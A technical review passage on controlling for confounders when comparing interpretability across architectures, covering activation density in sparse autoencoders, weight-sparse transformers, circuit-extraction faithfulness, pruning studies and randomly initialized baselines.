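In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagined, as an extreme case, an SAE in which most features each detect one specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a small group of uninterpretable features reconstructs everything else. Suppose 96,000 features detect token pairs, each scoring 0.9 for interpretability and firing on 1 token in 100,000, while another 4,000 each score 0.1 and fire on half of all tokens. The average score over features is 0.87. Weighting each feature by how often it fires gives an average of 0.10, because nearly all of the activity comes from the uninterpretable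 features.

Smith and colleagues also measured how interpretability scores vary with firing frequency in SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. A language model described each feature and estimated how strongly it would fire on new text. Scores fell as firing frequency rose, whether the SAE used few or many features per token. This could mean that frequent features are more tangled, but they also mention that these features may represent something meaningful that nobody has yet learned to interpret.

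Smith and colleagues then changed the training penalty to discourage features from firing on more than about 10% of tokens. This largely removed the frequent features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The unweighted average score showed no clear pattern across SAE designs, but the frequency-weighted average tended to be higher with the new penalty. They were still unsure this was an improvement, because the penalty might only split one obscure frequent feature into several obscure rarer ones. The same split could happen in an architecture that makes neurons fire less often.

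### What the strongest activations leave out

Density also depends on what counts as firing, since many units are never exactly zero. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) counts a feature as firing when its activation reaches 60% of its maximum. With a rule like this, a design that shrinks weak activations will appear to have units that fire less often, even if those activations still affect later layers.

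Such a design also benefits when raters see only the strongest activations. Suppose a neuron responds with similar strength to 1,000 text snippets, 300 about music and 700 about unrelated things. About 6 of the 20 strongest snippets will be about music, so a rater will find no single rule that explains them. If a new architecture makes the 700 unrelated activations ten times weaker, all 20 will be about music and the rater will judge the neuron interpretable, even though it still responds to the same 1,000 snippets.

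SoLU, the activation function that raised the share of apparently clear neurons, works in much this way. In the note they added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they had hoped a neuron that was monosemantic when it fired strongly would usually be monosemantic in general. Further experiments made them less optimistic, especially about networks built to make strong activations clear. They also acknowledge that raters saw few counterexamples (text that fits the proposed rule but doesn't activate the neuron), because such text appeared only if it was in the same snippet as a strong activation.

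Oikarinen and colleagues show that judging a description only by the strongest activations measures its recall. For example, if a neuron fires on pictures of pets, the description "animal" has perfect recall because it fits every picture that activates the neuron, even though the neuron does not fire on bears, monkeys or flamingos. Adding random inputs partly solves this problem. When half of the test inputs came from the strongest 0.2% of activations and half were random, correlation detected overly broad descriptions for only 60% of real units, compared with over 99% under uniform sampling.

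A better test samples the whole range of activation strengths. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength. They showed a person or a language model four passages from one group and one passage on which the feature did not activate, and asked which was the odd one out. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time overall and 78% for the strongest groups, compared with 20% for guessing. The weakest groups were harder, but accuracy stayed well above chance, so weak activations of SAE features carry some meaning.

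Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. They used five passages that activate the same feature, four strongly and one weakly. If a feature means the same thing whenever it fires, nobody should be able to identify the weak activation. Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. The same test could show whether weak and strong activations differ in meaning in an architecture like SoLU.

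Testing people on the full range is expensive because random inputs seldom contain a rare concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that checking one description of one neuron against a whole image dataset with three raters would cost about $600. They instead sample informative images more often and correct for this by giving them less weight, so an image that is 50 times as likely to appear as under uniform sampling counts one-fiftieth as much. This cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30.

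Rater mistakes are a bigger problem for rare concepts. The error rate in Oikarinen and colleagues' study was about 13%. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, raters at that rate will correctly label 87 of them and wrongly label 1,287 of the others as containing it. An architecture whose units fire less often could score worse for this reason alone. The researchers address this by combining several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to appear.

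### Matching density

The simplest control is to match the number of active units per input. Researchers can set this number directly in SAEs, but matching it equalizes only the average firing rate, so individual features can still fire at very different rates. Suppose two SAEs each have 1,000 features, with ten active on a typical token. In one, every feature might fire on 1% of tokens. In the other, ten features might fire on half of all tokens and the remaining 990 on about 0.5% each.

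The right number of active features may also differ between networks. An SAE with too few or too many tends to mix correlated concepts, so a number that suits one network may produce worse features in another. Researchers can train SAEs with several numbers of active features for each network and check whether the networks' interpretability ranking changes.

To control for the full distribution, researchers can compare units within density bins. Suppose rare units score 0.8 and frequent units 0.5 in both of two networks, but 80% of the first network's units are rare and only 30% of the second's. The overall averages are 0.74 and 0.59, and the whole gap comes from the different mix of units. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports separately for each frequency bin how well a classifier can predict SAE features, because the baseline accuracy and the number of positive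 training examples both depend on frequency.

A comparison at a single firing frequency can miss a real difference. Jedryszek and Crook studied an SAE trained on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, to see whether features that reappear in SAEs trained with other seeds are more interpretable. When they matched features on firing frequency, they found no difference, because both groups fell in a high-frequency range where almost no features were clearly interpretable. In a lower range, 9 of 17 recurring features passed their test, compared with 8 of the other 124. They chose that range after the null result and partly because other data suggested the effect was there, so the result probably overstates the general pattern. Plotting interpretability score against firing frequency across all frequencies avoids having to choose a range.

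Inactive examples need matching too. For a unit that fires on "return" in the programming language Go, a random inactive passage probably contains no code, so even the broad description "computer code" would be enough to predict that the unit is inactive there. *Hard negatives*, such as "return" in Python, resemble the active examples but don't activate the unit. They matter more for rare units, since random text is less likely to include them.

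In Jedryszek and Crook's experiment, a language model had to find the odd one out among five protein fragments, four of which activated a feature. It was right in 34.6% of ordinary trials. In 150 trials where the highlighted part of the odd fragment had the same most common amino acid as the others, the model's accuracy fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing. The model had mostly been recognizing amino acids and showed no sign of using their context.

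Highlighting can also give away the answer. If Jedryszek and Crook had highlighted random positions in the odd fragment, a simple rule based only on the highlighted positions would have identified that fragment 80% of the time, because real activations peaked at the center of each fragment. Instead, they copied a real activation pattern onto the odd fragment, which reduced the rule's accuracy to 20%, no better than guessing. Architectures with different activation patterns need the same precaution.

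### Single weights in sparse and dense transformers

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) applies several of these controls to individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short description can predict when a weight matters. A weight has no activation of its own, so they set it to zero and measured how much the model's prediction changed at each token. A language model examined the tokens with the largest changes and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

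To test a rule *f*, the researchers turned the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply. If *L* is the model's loss under each condition, the two measures are

recovery = [*L*(off) − *L*(on where *f* applies)] / [*L*(off) − *L*(on)]

inverse = [*L*(off) − *L*(on where *f* does not apply)] / [*L*(off) − *L*(on)]

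and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose turning a weight off raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.34005, recovery is 0.875. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.34036, the inverse is 0.10. The score is then the smaller of 0.875 and 0.90, so it is 0.875. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

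The trivial rule "always" gets a perfect score on these measures because it restores the weight everywhere, so recovery is 1 and the inverse is 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any rule that applies to more than half of all tokens. A random rule that applies to a share *p* of tokens scores about *p*, so under this cap it can't get much above 0.5.

The cap limits the advantage of broad rules but doesn't remove it. A rule that applies to half of all tokens scores about 0.5 by chance and has to capture only half of the remaining effect to pass, while a rule that applies to 1% of tokens has to capture about three-quarters. Repeating the comparison with lower caps would show whether broad rules contribute much to the gap between sparse and dense models.

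The researchers also tested whether rules generalize. They divided the text into 12 slices and used the first to write and select the rules. They scored each weight's best rule on one new slice, and separately on the other ten. A weight counted as *robustly* interpretable only if its rule's average score on those ten passed the threshold and was reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

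| Model | Original text | One new slice | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| SimpleStories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| SimpleStories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the rates on a single new slice. The robust rates are about half as high for sparse models and less than a fifth as high for dense ones.

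Only the two SimpleStories models, from the 2026 post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, share an architecture apart from the sparsity. The model from Gao and colleagues was trained on Python code and Pythia-70M on a broad mixture of text, so differences between those two could come from the data. The evidence for an effect of sparsity therefore comes mainly from the SimpleStories pair. On the original text, the sparse model had 1.6 times as many interpretable weights as the dense one. The ratio rose to 6.4 by the robust measure because the dense model's rate fell from 13.2% to 1.5%. Most of the dense model's apparent successes seem to be due to luck, since choosing the best of 100 rules makes some succeed by chance.

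But measurement noise could explain some of that fall. Both measures divide by the weight's total effect on the loss, which ranges from above 10⁻³ to below 10⁻⁶. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the loss changes the score by 0.001 if the total effect is 10⁻³, but by 0.1 if it is 10⁻⁵. Weights with small effects therefore have unstable scores and are less likely to pass the robust test, whether or not they have a clear function.

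Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim address this by binning weights by effect size. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with effects of at least 10⁻⁴ were robustly interpretable. The dense SimpleStories model had very few such weights, and the Pythia sample had none. Sparse models scored higher in every bin, but the bins with the most reliable scores contain hardly any dense weights.

The form of the rules might also favor sparse models. Most rules check a single token, and none tracks, for example, whether the text is inside a quotation. For one weight involved in closing strings in code, the best rule limited to the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. If dense weights depend more on distant context, their rates will be too low. Rule length doesn't explain the gap, since the typical rule was about 160 characters for both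 SimpleStories models. Using other language models to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but kept the models in the same order.

### When sparser firing is the mechanism

Matching density (how often units fire) makes sense if density differs for reasons unrelated to the property under test, such as different SAE settings. If an architecture is meant to help by making units fire less often, matching removes the effect researchers want to measure. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model keeps only 8 neurons active per layer. A baseline with the same density would need a similar restriction, making it nearly the same architecture.

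To study weight sparsity, Gao and colleagues force most weights to zero, but they also allow only one in four activations to be nonzero at most points in the network. It makes sense to apply the same activation limit to the dense baseline to isolate the effect of sparse weights. However, they also found that sparser weights make activity in the *residual stream*, the running list of values that each layer reads and updates, more concentrated even without a direct limit on it. Because weight sparsity causes this change, matching it in the baseline would hide part of the benefit.

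Gao and colleagues also found that weight-sparse models can have more active units before their features become polysemantic. The size of the benefit may therefore depend on how many active units researchers allow in both models. Both might have clear features when few units are active, but only the sparse model might still have them when more are active. Training each architecture with several activation limits and plotting the interpretability scores would show where the scores diverge.

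When rare firing is what makes units interpretable, researchers can leave firing rates unchanged and make the test equally difficult for each model. For Korznikov and colleagues' models, they could give the scorer equal numbers of active and inactive passages, sample the active ones from the full range of activation strengths, and choose inactive ones that closely resemble them. They could then check on ordinary text how often each description applies when the neuron is silent. If the sparse model kept its 20-point lead over the equally wide dense model, easier test examples would be unlikely to explain it.

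## Making circuit sizes comparable

Researchers have to search for a circuit before they can count its parts, so the count depends on the search as well as on the network. If the search works better on one architecture, that architecture will seem to have smaller circuits. Comparisons of circuit size can therefore be biased, even though counting parts looks more objective than asking people or language models whether a neuron makes sense.

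### How researchers extract a circuit

Gao and colleagues start with a task that has two possible answers, such as choosing between two closing quotation marks. They divide the network into *nodes*, each of which is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads a value from the residual stream or writes one to it. A neuron that reads one value and writes one value forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

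Each node *i* gets an adjustable number τᵢ between −1 and 1, called its mask. If τᵢ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the search replaces the node's activation with its average over the training text, so the node no longer carries any information about the input. The search adjusts all the masks together to minimize

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ is the penalty for each node. With a penalty of 0.0001, removing 100 nodes is worthwhile only if it raises the task loss by less than 0.01.

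Ordinary training methods can't optimize an on/off switch, because a small change in τᵢ has no effect unless τᵢ crosses zero. Gao and colleagues keep the switch when they run the network but treat it as a smooth curve when they calculate how to adjust the masks. They then find the number of nodes that brings the task loss to exactly 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 86% (*e*^−0.15).

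The search's settings, including the penalty and the learning rate, strongly affect the circuits it finds. Gao and colleagues ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task, and the circuits were poor at first but improved dramatically by the end. Researchers therefore need to tune the search equally hard for each architecture. Circuit size also depends on the type of search. Gao and colleagues got much larger circuits at every target loss when they ranked nodes by a quick estimate of their effect on the loss instead of learning masks.

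Researchers also have to decide what replaces the activation of a removed node. One option, *activation patching*, uses the node's value on a paired prompt with a different answer. In one of the 20 tasks, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching doesn't change the activations of nodes that carry the name, and the search can leave those nodes out of the circuit. *Mean ablation*, which replaces activations with their averages, shows that the model needs them. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores easier to get but produced less satisfactory circuits.

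### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

For their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They lowered the share of weights they kept over the first half of training. Training still updates the zeroed weights, so one can return if it grows larger than a weight that was kept. Each neuron ends up with only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

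The 20 tasks cover simple decisions in Python, such as whether a loop needs `in` or a colon, or whether one or two brackets should close a list. The researchers averaged circuit sizes across tasks with the geometric mean, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models of equal pretraining loss is measured in edges, and it was about the same at every task loss. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues say unstable training is another main limitation of the method.

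The circuits also passed two tests that the search doesn't optimize for. First, removing a circuit's few nodes from the full network severely damaged the network's performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. The second test used a circuit that counts nested brackets by detecting opening brackets and averaging the detector's output over all the preceding text. The average should fall as a list gets longer, so the model should start to mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

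But part of the difference comes from counting edges. Suppose a circuit contains 20 channels and 20 neurons that read from them. In a dense network, all 400 weights between them are nonzero. If only 1 weight in 100 were nonzero, the same number of nodes would have about 4 edges between them. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that sparse weights automatically give sparse connections between features if neurons and channels count as the features. Fewer connections make a circuit easier to trace, but an edge count alone can't show that the network uses fewer parts for the task.

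Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that mean ablation is a fairly weak test. A stricter one, *causal scrubbing*, replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, and this was much harder for their circuits to pass. They still consider mean ablation unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because pushing a network into an unusual state should hurt its performance far more often than help. That is probably true of a typical set of removed nodes, but the search chooses among an enormous number of sets and could find one of the rare ones that help.

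### Circuits that the model does not use

Jacob Drori tested this possibility in February 2026 in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He trained one dense and three sparse two-layer transformers on simple children's stories and extracted circuits for three tasks. The first was to choose the right pronoun, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". The second used two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and the third was to choose between a period and a question mark.

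Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so his sparse models had no automatic advantage. They still had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The comparison was not tightly controlled, since the models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights. Drori considered it only a replication of the main result.

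The sparse models were also 8 to 32 times as wide as the dense one, which gave the search more chances to find a small set of nodes that solves the task by luck. With 10,000 nodes instead of 1,000, there are about 10 billion times as many ways to choose ten of them.

Drori showed that lucky sets exist by extracting a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". About 30 nodes were enough to give the right word a probability of more than 95%, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. The real task's smaller circuit is some reassurance, but the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the behavior by choosing which nodes to remove. Running the nonsense task on both architectures would show whether lucky sets are easier to find in sparse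 or wide networks.

Comparing a circuit with random ones wouldn't expose the problem, because a circuit optimized for a nonsense task would presumably beat them too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random subgraphs that had the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all of its random counterparts. That rules out the possibility that just any subgraph of that size would work. The study also removed each circuit from the full model, which reduced accuracy on the task to zero or nearly zero. This second test is more informative because a nonsense circuit can't pass it, given that the full model can't do the nonsense task even with the circuit intact.

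Even when the task was real, some circuits worked differently from the model. In the full model, one attention head moves information from the name to the end of the sentence by attending strongly to the name. The extracted circuit was smaller than the real mechanism because it had no nodes for an important step, computing where to attend. The head therefore attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only nodes that fire strongly on names and hardly at all elsewhere.

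Other nodes had different meanings in the circuit than in the full model. One fired positively on male names in the full model but negatively on female names in the circuit. Another classified sentences as questions in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Someone who studied only the circuit would give a clear but incorrect description of what these nodes do in the full model.

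Some circuits also benefited from LayerNorm, which divides a layer's activations by their overall scale. Suppose 50 nodes each push the output one unit toward "he" and the scale is 10, so the signal after LayerNorm is 5. A circuit with only 5 of those nodes starts with a signal of 5, but if removing everything else shrinks the scale to 1, the signal after LayerNorm is still 5. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, he needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. This didn't solve the whole problem, because it made one model's circuits generalize better to new prompts and another's worse.

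The clearest evidence comes from repeating the search. In the task with two names, every search prompt had one male and one female name. A circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it must have been using mostly the correct rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender.

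Two different circuits for the same task could both be accurate, because a network may contain several mechanisms for that task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term *circuit non-uniqueness* for cases in which two different circuits both perform almost as well as the full model. Drori's wrong-rule circuits are a different case, because their outputs contradict the model's on prompts that the search did not use.

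The choice of ablation also had a large effect on circuit size. Drori usually replaced removed activations with zero because this gave much smaller circuits than replacing them with their mean. In hindsight he thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of 10. One of the original researchers commented that they had generally found smaller circuits under mean ablation. Researchers therefore can't assume that an ablation method has the same effect on every model, and it makes sense to compare architectures under both methods.

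Another comment on the post proposed a stronger test. If a search removes many nodes at once, it can choose a set whose harmful effects cancel out. To prevent this, an adversary could choose which of the unwanted nodes to remove, picking the combination that raises the loss most. A circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation would fail. The adversary needs limits, such as using one combination for a whole batch of text, or it could exploit random noise and break accurate circuits too.

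Drori stressed that his results show a flaw in the circuit-finding method and provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Sparse models might still have smaller circuits under a better search. He suggested finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and checking whether the original result holds.

### Equal fidelity and a finetuned dense control

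Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, built a more controlled comparison for image classifiers. Zhang took DeiT-III, a vision transformer already trained to classify photographs, and *pruned* it by permanently setting 70% or 90% of its weights to zero. The main pruning method, Wanda, removes weights that are small or usually receive weak inputs. Pruning damages a network, so Zhang trained the pruned versions for two more passes through the data. The original network classified 83.7% of test images correctly, compared with 80.4% after 70% pruning and 61.5% after 90% pruning.

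The extra training, or *finetuning*, is a confounder because it can change a network's interpretability even without pruning. Zhang therefore gave an unpruned copy of the network the same finetuning. One of the study's measures is how well individual neurons distinguish one class of image from the rest, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. It was 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 in the finetuned unpruned copy, and 0.791 in the network with 70% of its weights removed. Finetuning had therefore caused the drop, and pruning had slightly reduced it. Comparing only the original and pruned networks would have suggested that pruning made neurons less specific.

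For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decision about whether an image belongs to the class. Like Gao and colleagues, Zhang used learned masks and mean ablation, but changed the method to treat all the networks alike.

Zhang trained each circuit to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes, because a search that used the correct labels could find rules the network doesn't follow. In one test, much like Drori's nonsense task, Zhang searched for circuits that assigned images of an unrelated class to the target class. The resulting circuits did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the dense network's nodes. For the network with 90% of its weights removed, circuits trained on labels recognized their class better than the full network did (90.4% against 82.6%).

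A second change prevented LayerNorm from amplifying weak signals. Fixing its scale exactly, as Drori had done, was unstable here because ablation sometimes made activations very large, and dividing them by the smaller original scale caused numerical overflow. Nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang instead used a *LayerNorm clamp*, which divides by

max(*s*_full, *s*)

where *s*_full is the scale in the full network and *s* is the scale in the circuit. In the earlier example, the clamp would divide the circuit's 5 units by 10 instead of 1, leaving a signal of 0.5. If ablation raised the scale above 10, the clamp would use the larger value and avoid the overflow.

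The clamp changed the sign of the measured difference. In a check on 20 classes with the clamp, circuits from a network with 90% of its weights removed were 0.29 percentage points larger than the dense network's. When Zhang re-evaluated the same masks without the clamp, the pruned network's circuits were 2.32 points smaller. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, but a researcher who omitted the clamp could easily have concluded that pruning simplifies circuits.

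Zhang also compared circuits at equal *fidelity*, meaning equal agreement with their own networks, because a circuit can be smaller simply by being less accurate. Raw agreement is misleading when a network rarely predicts the class, just as accuracy is for units that rarely fire. Zhang used Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

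Suppose a network and its circuit agree on 90% of images. If each classifies 40% of the images as "alligator", they would agree on 52% by chance (0.4² + 0.6²), and κ is 0.79. If each classifies 10% as "alligator", chance agreement rises to 82% and κ falls to 0.44.

For each class, Zhang found the network whose circuit had the lowest κ and trimmed the other networks' circuits until their κ fell to that value. The dense network's alligator circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the lowest was 0.68, so trimming reduced the dense circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes. Matching raw agreement rather than κ would have made one heavily pruned network look simpler, with circuits of 14.2% of the nodes instead of 15.9%.

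### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

Zhang also tested whether pruning makes the weights more modular, meaning that the neurons split into groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Sparsity alone makes a network easier to split, so Zhang compared each network with copies whose weights, including the zeros, were randomly shuffled. The *modularity gap* is how much more cleanly the real network splits than its shuffled copies.

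| | Dense | Finetuned dense | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | +0.24 points | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit weights, share of those remaining | 22.8% | not compared | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Pruning 70% of the weights doubled the gap and pruning 90% nearly quadrupled it, while finetuning alone had no effect. When Zhang shuffled only the remaining weights and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% pruning was 0.33 instead of 0.54, so most of the added modularity comes from which weights pruning removed.

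Across four networks pruned with Wanda, circuits used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more nodes than the dense network's circuits. Finetuning accounts for part of this increase. In a separate comparison of three networks, the finetuned dense copy's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original's, and those of the network with 70% of its weights removed were another 0.58 points larger.

Counting weights would have exaggerated how much pruning helped in Zhang's experiments. Circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights after 70% pruning and 9 times fewer after 90%, but the network as a whole had 3.3 and 10 times fewer. The circuits therefore made up at least as large a share of the network's weights as before pruning.

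The result is fairly robust. Zhang tried other node penalties, other levels of fidelity and a second vision transformer, and the pruned networks' circuits were never reliably smaller. Circuits were no smaller even in the 90% pruned networks, whose much lower accuracy might have been expected to simplify their decisions.

However, mean ablation could have put the pruned networks at a disadvantage. When Zhang ablated a random 10% of nodes, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the networks with 70% pruning kept about half, and those with 90% pruning kept almost none. Such fragile networks may need larger circuits to withstand the ablation. When Zhang repeated the circuit size comparison using activations from other images instead of averages, a network with 70% of its weights removed still had larger circuits than the dense one, but the difference disappeared at 90%. The results are therefore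 stronger evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits than that it enlarges them.

Zhang also checked that the circuits contain what each class depends on. After removing 70% of the dense network's weights without finetuning, Zhang restored some of the weights inside one class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes overall, while restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. The search hadn't optimized for this, so the result is good evidence that the circuits are real. But Zhang ran the test only on dense circuits, so the result doesn't show that the search works equally well on pruned networks.

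A circuit's size is more reproducible than its contents. When Zhang repeated a search with the images in the same order, the two circuits had similar sizes but shared only 65% of the nodes that appeared in either. Image order also affected the size difference between networks. One pruned network's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense network's when all the images of the class came first, but 1.46 points larger when the images were shuffled.

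Comparing the contents of circuits across architectures is even harder. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They listed the ten most heavily used attention heads in each circuit and divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. Between the dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero, this overlap was 0.67. But many heads had tied scores, and Sheng and Fu had broken ties by the heads' order in the network. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.16, about the same as a random baseline. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with the extraction method.

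### Why training sparse and pruning afterwards may differ

The results for sparse language models and pruned image classifiers seem to conflict, but the studies differ in several ways:

| | Gao and colleagues | Drori | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Language models | Language models | Image classifiers |
| When weights become zero | During training | During training | After training |
| Circuits must reproduce | Correct answers | Correct answers | The network's own decisions |
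| Main count | Edges | Nodes | Nodes |
| Sparse circuits | About 16 times smaller | Usually smaller | Slightly larger |

Part of the conflict disappears when we compare the same kind of count, because Zhang also found far fewer weights in the circuits of pruned networks. But Drori found fewer nodes in most of his comparisons, so the choice of count can't explain the whole conflict.

Zhang suggests that it matters when a network becomes sparse. A network trained with few connections can organize its computation around them. If spreading a concept over 50 neurons takes more connections than the network has, training has to produce a more compact arrangement, and under Gao and colleagues' method, the set of connections in use can keep changing. Pruning starts from a network already trained with plenty of connections. If that network spreads a concept over 50 neurons, removing most of their weights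 may leave all 50 involved, each with fewer inputs. Zhang then finetuned the remaining weights for only two passes through the data, without restoring any of the removed ones. Neither pruning method took into account which weights served which class, so nothing in the process favored using fewer nodes for each class.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. It alternates between removing edges that matter little for one behavior and retraining the network. For the smallest circuits (16 edges or fewer), this gradual method kept 96.5% accuracy. Removing the same number of edges in five stages kept 45%, and removing them all at once kept 2.6%. Retraining without removing any edges did not concentrate the behavior in fewer edges. A trained network can therefore reorganize around a small circuit, but it needs repeated pruning and retraining aimed at that behavior.

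A network can also become sparser after training if it gets new units. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, took a matrix of weights *W* from a trained language model and approximated it as the product of two sparse matrices:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The original neurons may mix many functions, but the new units can divide the same computation differently. Yan and colleagues compared their method, at nearly equal loss, with others that replace part of a model with more interpretable units. Circuits found with their method needed fewer edges to preserve a task, and removing fewer edges was enough to disrupt it.

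Yan and colleagues also tested whether any new set of units would have helped by splitting a matrix into two dense ones in ways that reproduced it exactly. The resulting circuits needed more edges, so the advantage came from sparse connections, not from factorization alone. This comparison also counts edges, and dense units start with far more of them.

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small and finetuned the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model that was trained from scratch with sparse weights and had about the same number of nonzero weights. The two models had circuits of similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch did little or no harm, so the search had not found parts that the model needed. Small circuits therefore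 don't require training with sparse weights from scratch, and such training doesn't guarantee that a search will find circuits the model needs.

If a method simplifies a trained network by changing it, the circuits found afterward may not describe the original network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared the attention patterns of language models before and after training them to use fewer connections. The match was limited but reliably better than chance, which suggests that the models kept some of their original mechanisms and reorganized others. This reorganization matters if the goal is to understand the original model rather than to use the simplified one.

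Zhang proposes testing the timing explanation by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. A full comparison would also include a dense network, a finetuned dense copy, and a network pruned after training until it has as many nonzero weights as the sparse one. Researchers could then search all four for circuits using the same method, with the clamp, equal fidelity and equal tuning, and count both nodes and edges. If only the network trained with sparse weights had circuits with fewer nodes, the timing of sparsity would be the likely cause.

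## Subtracting the score of an untrained network

A network can get a good interpretability score before it has learned anything. An untrained language model turns the word "papers" into the same list of numbers each time it appears, so some direction in its activations will respond to "papers" and little else. That direction would be easy to describe, even though training did not produce it. Researchers can measure this artifact with a *randomly initialized control*, which is a network with the same architecture but untrained or re-randomized weights. They score the control the same way and compare the result with the trained network's score.

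Some architectures probably benefit from the artifact more than others. The language model in *Sparse Transformer*, for example, would keep only 8 neurons active per layer even with random weights, so the average neuron would fire very rarely, perhaps on just a few distinct words, while a neuron in an ordinary untrained network would respond to many. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router with random weights may still send nearly every "return" to the same expert, which makes the task easy for a probe on that expert. Comparing only trained networks can't separate these advantages from what the networks learned.

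Probes have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment with 300 sentences from film reviews and a version of the language model BERT with random weights. A simple probe trained on the network's activations classified the sentences as positive or negative better than chance. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence, and some words are more common in positive reviews.

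The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent activity related to emotions because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. That correction is enough when an apparent effect is due to luck, but not when the effect is larger than chance and still no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore recommends testing findings against randomized networks as well.

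### Four altered versions of a trained network

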